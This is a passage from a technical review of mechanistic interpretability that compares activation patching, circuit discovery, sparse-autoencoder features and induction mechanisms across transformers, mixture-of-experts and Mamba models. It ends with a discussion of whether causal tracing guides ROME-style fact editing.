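Restoring several neighbouring layers together usually has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that with three layers, the peak for joint restoration was 1.40 times the sum. With five layers it was 1.75 times, and with ten, 1.59. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Restoring a whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or the layers may do something together that none does alone.

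A fixed window of layers also covers a different share of each model. Choe and colleagues blocked five consecutive layers in every model, which is about 10% of GPT-2 XL (48 layers), 18% of Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) and 31% of Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers). One of their severing experiments covered layers 0 to 15, which is a third of GPT-2 XL but all of the Llama model. This could account for some of the apparent difference between the families. It can't easily explain the extra early attention in Qwen, because Qwen's share lies between the other two.

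### What counts as recovery

The same increase in the right answer's logit can raise its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but a probability of 25% to about 71%. A component could therefore do exactly the same thing in two models and seem far more important in the one that already gave the right answer a higher probability.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, the right answer's logit minus that of a wrong one. To compare models, it helps to divide by the amount that the corruption removed, as Sharma and colleagues did with probabilities:

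recovered share = (D_restored − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

D is the logit difference in each run.

This choice affects even the best-known part of the GPT result, the importance of the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. With replaced subjects, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect in the last case. A researcher who replicated the work using only logit differences might conclude that the last token stands out less in their model than in GPT-2 XL, even though it also stands out less in GPT-2 XL when measured that way.

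Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted run gives that answer a probability of 3%, no component can lower it by more than three percentage points. The logit difference has no such floor, but it can rise just because a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether this happened. When Lu and colleagues restored expert 69 in Qwen3, the right answer's logit rose by 0.394 and the wrong one's fell by 0.069, so most of the recovery came from the right answer's logit.

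CLIP-Score, the usual measure for image generators, can change with anything the caption mentions, and Basu and colleagues reduced it to a yes-or-no result with their threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such thresholds can make real contributors look irrelevant, or attribute the whole result to one of many contributors. A closer equivalent of the logit difference would be the picture's similarity to "a house in the style of Van Gogh" minus its similarity to the same caption with "Monet" in place of "Van Gogh". Even then, a CLIP-Score of 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 are not comparable, so comparisons between image and language models should rely on how the layers rank or on their share of the total effect.

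### Layer numbers and relative depth

The word "middle" causes a simpler confusion. Layers 4 to 7 of the 32-layer language model in LLaVA lie in its first quarter, but someone might call them middle layers. If numbering starts at 0, layer *l* of a model with L layers spans l/L to (l + 1)/L of the depth. Layers 4 to 7 of 32 therefore span 12.5% to 25%, and layer 15 of GPT-2 XL spans 31% to 33%. The layers that Lu and colleagues selected in their two mixture-of-experts models, 44 of 48 and 19 of 32, are at about 93% and 61%.

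Comparing layers by their share of total depth can also mislead. If every model needs about three layers to combine the tokens of a name, that work takes up 6% of a 48-layer model and 19% of a 16-layer one. Reporting the share, the layer number and the total number of layers is safest.

The depth at which researchers find a circuit also depends on the method they use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate each component's importance from gradients or a similar backward signal. Both placed most of the circuits in later layers, but EAP-IG selected more components from early layers than RelP did in the same models.

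### How stable is a circuit within one model?

The choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of method. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to identify the indirect object, and its variants included sentences with three people instead of two. For each variant, the researchers found a circuit using 600 prompts. They then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task:

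shortfall = faithfulness of the circuit found on that variant − faithfulness of the circuit found on the other one

To allow for chance, they resampled the test prompts many times and counted a failure only when the shortfall exceeded the resulting variation. Even though the model and the task stayed the same, only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and 7 in neither.

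That fraction depends heavily on entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. In this task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. All nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions. Even so, some failures in entity binding were large. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

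A circuit with high faithfulness is not necessarily a single mechanism, either. The same researchers searched for one circuit in Llama using an equal mix of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as that of the circuits found for each task separately. The arithmetic circuit alone scored −0.17 on entity binding. Nearly all the combined circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Two laboratories that mix easy and hard examples in different proportions could therefore find different circuits in the same model, both with high faithfulness.

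*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* asks whether a circuit is consistent across examples and specific to its task. It covers six tasks in five models. For each example, the circuit was the top 10% of components, and the task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the examples. The table gives the results for EAP-IG first and RelP second:

| | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
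|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Neither whole components nor individual neurons give a good basis for comparing models. Two models' circuits might share attention heads and MLPs just because every task uses them, and might differ in their neurons just because the neurons in a circuit vary from one example to the next. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token.

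The two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model overlapped surprisingly little, with an average intersection over union of 0.23 at the level of heads and MLPs. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. An overlap of 0.23 between two models would therefore be hard to interpret if the studies had used different methods.

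The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored a published circuit for the indirect-object task. Replacing the disabled activations with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and the scores rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages. Disabling connections at specific token positions instead of whole components gave a median score well over 100%. A threshold such as 80% faithfulness therefore means different things in different papers.

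### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers may find more than one circuit for the same behavior even when the model, task, examples and method are held fixed. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies the indirect object, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, which is 4.1% of the connections found in either. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the right name in every test sentence.

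Each circuit also passed the usual test of necessity. With either one removed, the rest of the network chose the right name only about 46% of the time, no better than guessing between two names. But removing the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second intact. So a circuit can pass the test without being the only one able to do the task. As Chen and colleagues found more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. One circuit had just three connections, and the researchers could still find good alternatives after removing any one of the three.

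They conclude that several mechanisms support the task in normal operation, unlike backups that become active only after damage. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because setting over 95% of the connections to zero is far from normal operation. A search among more than 30,000 connections may also find combinations that can choose between two names but that the intact model doesn't use for the task. The three-connection circuit makes this possibility hard to dismiss.

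Either explanation weakens the usual argument from a failed replication. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes the general point that disabling a circuit shows the effect of that intervention on those prompts, but not that the behaviour has a unique location. If one group finds circuit A in one model and another finds circuit B in a second, each model might contain both circuits. A better test would be to search the second model for a circuit like A, for example by rewarding overlap in function or relative depth, and to report a difference only if that search fails.

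### Patching in mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary transformer, a patch changes the inputs of later layers, but the layers stay the same. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router in each later layer may select different experts in response to the changed input. Barez and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the new experts.

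In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the effect of replacing experts depends on later layers switching experts in response. They tested Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, which select eight experts per layer from 256 and 128 respectively. They replaced active experts at up to three layers and recorded the change in the logit difference between two answers, then repeated the test while forcing later layers to keep their original experts. The average size of the effect was then 91% of its normal value in Qwen and 93% in Gemma.

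Rerouting can raise the score for one prompt and lower it for another, which would leave the average size of the effect almost unchanged, so these figures do not mean that rerouting accounts for less than a tenth of each effect. Its influence is clearer in the prediction errors. An estimate based on gradients and second derivatives missed the true effect in Qwen by 0.055 on average when later experts could change, and by 0.0002 when they could not. In Gemma, the error fell from 0.12 to 0.001. Computing the derivatives at 20 points instead of five barely helped, because the score can jump when one expert replaces another.

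Attribution patching uses a simpler version of the same estimate. It may therefore work well in an ordinary transformer but miss important components in a mixture-of-experts model, even if the two models recall facts in the same way. Xu and colleagues reduced the error by adding an estimate of how later experts would change, but their method currently takes more compute than running the patched model.

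A careful study can report the effect both with free routing and with the later experts fixed. Lu and colleagues measured single experts under the routing observed in each run, so their results do not show what would happen if the router could replace a missing expert. They present Qwen3 and Mixtral as two case studies instead of a controlled comparison, partly because each model had its own set of usable facts. Of the candidates they examined, 66% passed the filters for Qwen3 and 44% for Mixtral.

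### A worked comparison of two models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether early MLPs matter more than early attention for factual recall in both GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two models are similar in size, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28.

1. **State the claim as a quantity.** Here it is the recovered share when early MLP outputs are restored at the subject's last token, minus the recovered share for early attention outputs. "Early" means the first half of the layers.
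2. **Use the same facts.** Both models must know each fact, and both answers in a pair must be single tokens in both vocabularies. The two subjects must have the same number of tokens as each other within each model.
3. **Separate searching from testing.** Half of the facts serve to choose the best window of layers in each model, and the other half to measure its effect. Otherwise, the model with more windows to choose from has an advantage.
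4. **Match the windows.** Seven layers of GPT-2 XL and four of Qwen both cover about 14% of the depth. Single layers, and windows with equal numbers of layers, show whether the result depends on this choice.
5. **Vary the corruption and the direction.** The researcher replaces the subject, repeats the test with noise scaled to each model, and then disables the same components in clean runs. Disabling MLPs and attention together helps to reveal backups.
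6. **Add controls.** One is to restore the same number of randomly chosen layers of the same type. Another is to insert the state from an unrelated fact, as Lu and colleagues did for expert 69 in Qwen3.
7. **Measure the variation within each model.** The researcher rewords the prompts, repeats everything, and calculates uncertainty by resampling whole types of fact, such as capitals or employers, since facts of one type tend to behave alike.

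In an invented result, GPT-2 XL has a logit difference of 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, where it prefers the other subject's answer. Restoring early MLPs brings it to −1.2, a recovered share of 4.8/12 = 0.40. Restoring early attention brings it to −4.8, a share of 0.10. The MLP advantage is therefore 0.30. For disabling, the researcher calculates the share of the logit difference lost instead of recovered. The full set of results might look like this:

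| MLP advantage over attention (invented) | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring, subject replaced | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Restoring, subject replaced, prompts reworded | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Restoring, noise | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Disabling | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Rewording the prompts changes the result by 0.04 in each model, while the gap between the models is at least 0.20 in all three restoration tests. The gap is therefore unlikely to be explained by the wording or the corruption. If rewording had changed either model's result by 0.30, the wording could have explained the gap.

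However, disabling leaves a gap of only 0.04. The researcher could report that early attention restores the answer about as well as early MLPs do in Qwen but not in GPT-2 XL, and that both models depend more on their early MLPs. These results would not support the claim that Qwen recalls facts through attention instead of MLPs. The researcher also couldn't attribute the result to Qwen's design, because with only one trained copy of each model, it could come from chance differences between training runs. The Pythia models were trained with nine random seeds, so the researcher could use them to measure that variation too.

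## Do the same features and circuits recur across language models?

Mamba recalls facts without the MLPs that GPT relies on, but it could still represent text with mostly the same features, or follow the same steps using different components. Features are easier to compare than circuits because training a sparse autoencoder requires only a model's activations, regardless of architecture.

### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

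Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. The two models share a tokenizer, so their activations line up token by token. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of each model and ran a million tokens of text through both. For each Pythia feature *i*, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature *j* that activates most nearly in step with it:

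match(i) = maxⱼ corr(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the two features' activations on every token, and corr is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the activations rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Among nearly 590,000 candidates, the best match for any feature will correlate with it slightly by chance, so the researchers also matched Pythia's features against a random autoencoder of the same size and sparsity. For an upper reference point, they used a second Pythia trained from another seed and a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

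| Pythia's features matched against | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A random autoencoder | below 0.20 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A second Pythia | 0.725 |
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

Retraining only the autoencoders lowers the average match from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining Pythia as well lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.044 more. Subtracting averages is crude, but it suggests architecture is the smallest of the three sources of disagreement. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the match in the retrained Pythia. Matched features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba.

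Individual neurons matched far less well. Pythia's MLP neurons had an average correlation of 0.291 with their closest matches in Mamba, so a researcher who compared only neurons would have concluded that the two models have little in common.

The share of features with no match is harder to measure, because a low correlation doesn't mean that Mamba lacks the feature. Over 55% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.7 with a Mamba feature, and over 25% had one above 0.95. The near-perfect matches are mostly features for a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Features for a broader theme tend to score between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Two features that both respond to books and similar works have a correlation of only 0.355. GPT-4o could not identify a consistent meaning for most features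 that scored below about 0.2. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that exists in only one of the architectures.

The evidence is therefore strongest for features so simple that any good model of English would need them. It also covers only when features activate, and two features that activate together may affect the output differently. Within those limits, the result seems fairly general. Wang and colleagues replicated it with 2.8-billion-parameter versions of both models and, in a 2024 preprint of the same paper, reported similar results for RWKV, another recurrent architecture.

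### Autoencoders that disagree about the same model

The largest loss in that comparison came from the sparse autoencoders used to find the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, studied this loss directly. They trained two autoencoders on one MLP of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each feature in an autoencoder has an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that writes it back. They matched the two autoencoders' features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, each time choosing the pairing with the greatest overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

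Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even with nine autoencoders on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of the feature predicted its activations well. The feature matched to it in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

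The average correlation of 0.806 and the 42% figure aren't directly comparable because the two studies set different standards. Paulo and Belrose required a one-to-one match of directions, which is more demanding than searching every layer for a feature that activates at similar times, as *Towards Universality* did. The main experiments in *Towards Universality* also used an older type of autoencoder, L1, which penalizes total activation, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. They found that L1 autoencoders agree more across seeds than TopK ones.

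A shared seed can also make features look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that successfully matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Google DeepMind had started all the autoencoders used in that study from the same seed, which probably accounts for some of the success.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which features fail to reappear. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar decoder vector. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

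Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of deleting random sets of stable and unstable features. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features activate less often, but deleting the stable ones still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features more often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. 20 of these features lay in a single plane, which many different sets of directions describe about equally well, so each autoencoder learned a different set. A learned feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the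 time, while the rest nearly always did. The experiment shows only that real unstable features could arise in the same way. If they do, researchers should compare the regions that two models use as well as their individual features.

More training reduced the share of unstable features in the GPT-2 experiment, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. L1 autoencoders had almost no unstable features, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features either. On Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

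Given these results, if a feature from one model has no match in another, the second model may lack it, or the second autoencoder may have divided the same region differently. Training several autoencoders on each model would help distinguish these cases. A control by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that checking whether features recur across autoencoders can also reveal problems that description scores miss. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the stable features largely disappeared, but automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well.

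### Induction in Mamba

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether circuits recur across models. Induction heads and a few other types of head recur in many transformers. But the review also cites two models that started from different weights and learned qualitatively different circuits for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

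Induction is a natural test for Mamba, which can continue repeated sequences without attention heads. If a text contains "Space Needle is" and later "Space" again, the model should predict "Needle". A transformer's induction circuit stores the link between the two words at the position of "Needle".

Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for the equivalent in Mamba-130M. The recurrent state in layer 17 had by far the largest effect, and layer 20 had a weaker one. In layer 17, information about "Needle" entered the state at "is", one token later than expected. The short convolution combined "Space" and "Needle" there, and the recurrent state carried the pair forward to the second "Space".

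Both models therefore pair a token with its predecessor, store the pair and retrieve it when the first token appears again. They do this with different components, as text and image circuits in one multimodal model can. The architecture does not require the one-token delay, which Wang and colleagues call "off by one", because at "Needle" the convolution already has access to both tokens and could write them to the state immediately. The researchers saw the same delay in an early look at indirect object identification and do not know what causes it.

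Although the delay is small, a researcher who tested only the token position used in the transformer literature might report that Mamba has no induction circuit, because patching the input to Mamba's state at that position, "Needle", had no substantial effect.

### Associative recall in seven architectures

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on a task that isolates this ability. Each input lists pairs of keys and values, then repeats one of the keys, and the model has to give the value that followed that key earlier. For the input "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right answer is 3.

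They corrupted the earlier "C" and then restored the state entering the second layer at one of three positions. If restoring it at the value ("3") brings the right answer back, the first layer has attached the key to the value, as an induction circuit does. If restoring it at the final "C" brings the answer back, the first layer has retrieved the answer by itself. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the widest models of four architectures. Based combines short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation, and DeltaNet is a recurrent design.

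| | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The other three architectures (Hyena, H3 and BaseConv) did poorly at the task. It looks clear that, among those that could do it, the transformer and Based use induction and Mamba and DeltaNet do not, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

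Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers. In every trained copy that could do the task, they restored the output of the short convolution instead of the state between layers. In nine of ten copies, the first layer's convolution had moved the information about the key to the *next* key, the token just after the value ("F" in the example). Wang and colleagues found the same one-token delay in a Mamba trained on ordinary text, whereas these models were trained only on lists of symbols. Mamba pairs and retrieves within a single layer, so the test between layers had missed the pairing. Arora and colleagues changed their minds about Mamba and decided that this still counts as induction.

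The induction claim transfers to Mamba only when worded broadly. Mamba first associates two tokens and then retrieves one from the other, but it does not store the association at the value or need two layers.

The same architecture can also use different mechanisms for different tasks. When Arora and colleagues removed Mamba's convolutions, it could not learn the list task. They then designed a harder task in which a key and its value can be several tokens apart, as in "John had some chicken". Mamba learned this one even without convolutions, by attaching the key to the value over two layers as a transformer does. All these models were tiny and trained on artificial data, so the experiments are better evidence of what the architectures can learn than of what large language models do.

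### What does a high similarity score show?

Matching circuits one by one is slow, and some researchers compare whole representations instead. *Convergence Without Understanding* did so for 14 language models from eight families, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Its measure is again CKA. For each model, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of every problem. With the states of two models as the rows of matrices X and Y, and the average of each column subtracted:

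CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. You get the same number if you list, for each model, how similar its states are for every pair of problems, and then compare the two lists. CKA is high if both models place the same problems close together and the same problems far apart. It doesn't change if one model's states are rotated or all rescaled by the same factor.

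The study divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before this "decision" point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs of models. According to the paper, these results suggest that findings about how models process their input, including induction and factual recall, should carry over between architectures, but findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't.

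That boundary seems too sharp. Elsewhere the paper reports a similarity of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, but it doesn't explain why the layers after the decision point average only 0.274. The first half of the inference is also weak, because two models can produce similar states in different ways.

The models' representations are similar partly because all the models were given the same problems. An arithmetic word problem looks very different from a sentence with four possible endings, so nearly any network that represents its input will group the two types separately. Shared architecture also contributes, as the higher similarity of untrained models suggests. Neither explanation requires the models to share an algorithm or the common model of reality that the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes.

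Several of the paper's own results also suggest that the similarity does not come from shared reasoning, which one would expect to make models more similar when they solve a problem or give the same answer. Models were more similar on the problems most of them failed (0.897) than on those most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics reversed this pattern. Pairs of models were also more similar when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

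The researchers also tested whether shared information affects the answers. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answers were right achieved 66% accuracy on other models, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions the probe used changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. The shared information therefore hardly affects the output, but this is a rather easy case, because a model has no obvious need for information about whether it will be right in order to answer. Removing a direction that represents the answer itself would be a harder test.

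### Do attention types differ?

*Convergence Without Understanding* also reports that the type of attention affects how much a single head matters. In multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, several heads share one set to save memory. The researchers disabled one head at a time in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Disabling the most important head changed 43% to 63% of the answers in the four models labelled multi-head, and 20% in the two labelled grouped-query. If this is right, circuits found in older multi-head models may be a poor guide to newer grouped-query models.

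However, two of the four models labeled multi-head are Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses Qwen2.5 as its grouped-query example and Pythia as its multi-head one. With the labels corrected, the grouped-query models range from 20% to 63%. Both remaining multi-head models fall within that range, and the difference between the types disappears.

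Venkatesh reports a difference in the other direction, with circuits in grouped-query models being more stable and concentrated in fewer components. But Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention type. Isolating it would require two models that differ only in how their attention heads share keys and values.

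### Translating a circuit from a small model to a larger one

If larger models use roughly the same circuits as smaller ones, researchers might be able to translate a circuit instead of finding it again. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this within the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their method works as follows:

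1. In the small model, attribution patching gives every attention head and MLP an importance score for a task. The scores form a list *s*, with 528 entries for the 1-billion-parameter Llama.
2. A matrix *W* turns this list into predicted scores for the larger model's components: ŝ = sW. The 3-billion-parameter Llama has 700 of them.
3. A function squeezes each predicted score into a number *m* between 0 and 1, which sets how far to restore that component in a corrupted run: new activation = m · clean + (1 − m) · corrupted.
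4. Training adjusts *W* until the larger model's output resembles its output in the clean run, with a penalty for restoring too much.

Training therefore never uses a known circuit in the larger model. To test the result, the researchers kept the top-ranked components, disabled the rest, and averaged faithfulness over circuits of many sizes.

The method worked well from the 1-billion-parameter to the 3-billion-parameter Llama. For each of six tasks, the circuit was translated with a matrix trained only on the other five. The translated circuits scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for an untrained matrix. Shuffling the small model's scores usually removed most of the gain, so the matrix did use information about which components matter in that model. Assigning components by relative depth alone scored 0.25 on every task, no better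 than the untrained matrix. Relative depth therefore did not help to pick out individual heads and MLPs here, though it may help to locate similar features in Pythia and Mamba.

Other pairs of models did worse. The table shows results for each pair's best translated circuit on a multiple-choice task. Shao and colleagues calculate the share recovered by dividing the translated score by the direct one. An untrained matrix already scores at least 0.25, so the last column gives the share after subtracting that baseline from both scores.

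| Models (billions of parameters) | Translated | Direct | Share recovered | Share above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → 3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 1 → 8 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3 → 8 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5 → 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5 → 3 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 1.5 → 3 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The translated circuits for the two larger Llama models are about equally good (0.48 and 0.51). Recovery looks perfect in the first row mainly because the direct method did poorly on the 3-billion-parameter model. Almost nothing transferred between the Qwen models. Shao and colleagues suggest that translation gets harder as the gap between models grows, but the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models were one of the worst pairs despite having almost the same number of components (360 and 364).

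The matrix also has to be trained on data from the larger model. For the leave-one-out tests, Shao and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of prompts from the other tasks, intervening in the larger model throughout. The method could save work for someone who wants circuits for many tasks in one model, but it can't predict a circuit in a model whose internals nobody has studied yet. They did not try to translate a circuit from Llama to Qwen, or from a transformer to Mamba.

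## Does finding a location tell you where to intervene?

A lab that wants to correct an outdated fact or delete a copyrighted picture from a model has to decide which weights to change, and tracing seems like an obvious guide. Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit the MLPs they had identified by tracing, and took the success of the edits as support for the tracing. Other groups have since used localization to choose where to edit Mamba, image generators and multimodal models.

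### Tracing and editing in GPT models

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing effects with editing success for individual facts. The original comparison showed that, on average, tracing effects peak in the early-to-middle layers and edits also work well there. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, tracing effects and editing success should also match for individual facts. Edits at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6, and less well for facts whose effect peaks at layer 18.

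The experiment used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, the researchers did the following:

1. They traced the MLPs in windows of five layers, using noise, and recorded the largest effect at any token for each layer.
2. They used ROME to insert a false answer, separately at each of nine layers between the first and the last.
3. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

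rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raises the false answer from 0.02 to 0.95, for example, scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

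Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Other experiments in the paper largely avoid this problem. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and ordinary fine-tuning. They varied the goal too, for example by erasing the true answer or strengthening it. Averaged over these experiments, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The negative result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they scored edits on paraphrases or on similar subjects.

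Tracing was most informative when the task was to train the model to give the right answer even though noise had corrupted the subject. That task has little practical use, but it is almost the same as causal tracing.

The proposed explanation is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contributed. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they point out that swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages it, so one would expect the depth at which information enters to matter more than it did here.

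The result concerns which layer to edit. Causal tracing also highlighted the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there, on average, than at other tokens. The experiments covered two GPT models with at most 6 billion parameters and used only short factual prompts in English.

### Is the old answer gone?

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute this to the kind of localization it performs. Causal tracing and attribution patching measure a component's effect on the output, so they may favour components that put an already retrieved fact into the form the prompt requires. Changing those components would leave the fact in the model, and a differently worded question could still retrieve it.

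They looked instead for the MLPs that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, they used path patching twice, first to find the components that write the answer directly to the output, then to find the MLPs that act through those components.

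They then fine-tuned only the selected components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and put the edits through two demanding tests. One asked for the same facts in a multiple-choice format. The other retrained the edited model on the true answers to half of the edited facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the retrieval MLPs held up best, while edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching often did no better than updating the entire model. The controls included randomly chosen MLPs and all MLPs together, so the advantage doesn't come from editing just any MLPs.

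The two papers are compatible. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the model gives the new answer, while Guo and colleagues also tested how easily the old one returns. *Mechanistic Unlearning* selects its layers for a whole set of facts, so it does not show that locating a single fact helps to edit it.

### ROME in Mamba

We only partly know whether the negative result holds outside transformers. Sharma and colleagues used ROME to edit 2,000 facts in Mamba-2.8b, testing each of the three weight matrices in a MambaBlock: W_a (recurrent path), W_g (gate) and Wₒ (output). Their score combines success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases, and leaving similar subjects unchanged. Edits to any of the three matrices scored well over a range of early and middle layers so, as in GPT-J, an edit does not have to target one exact location.

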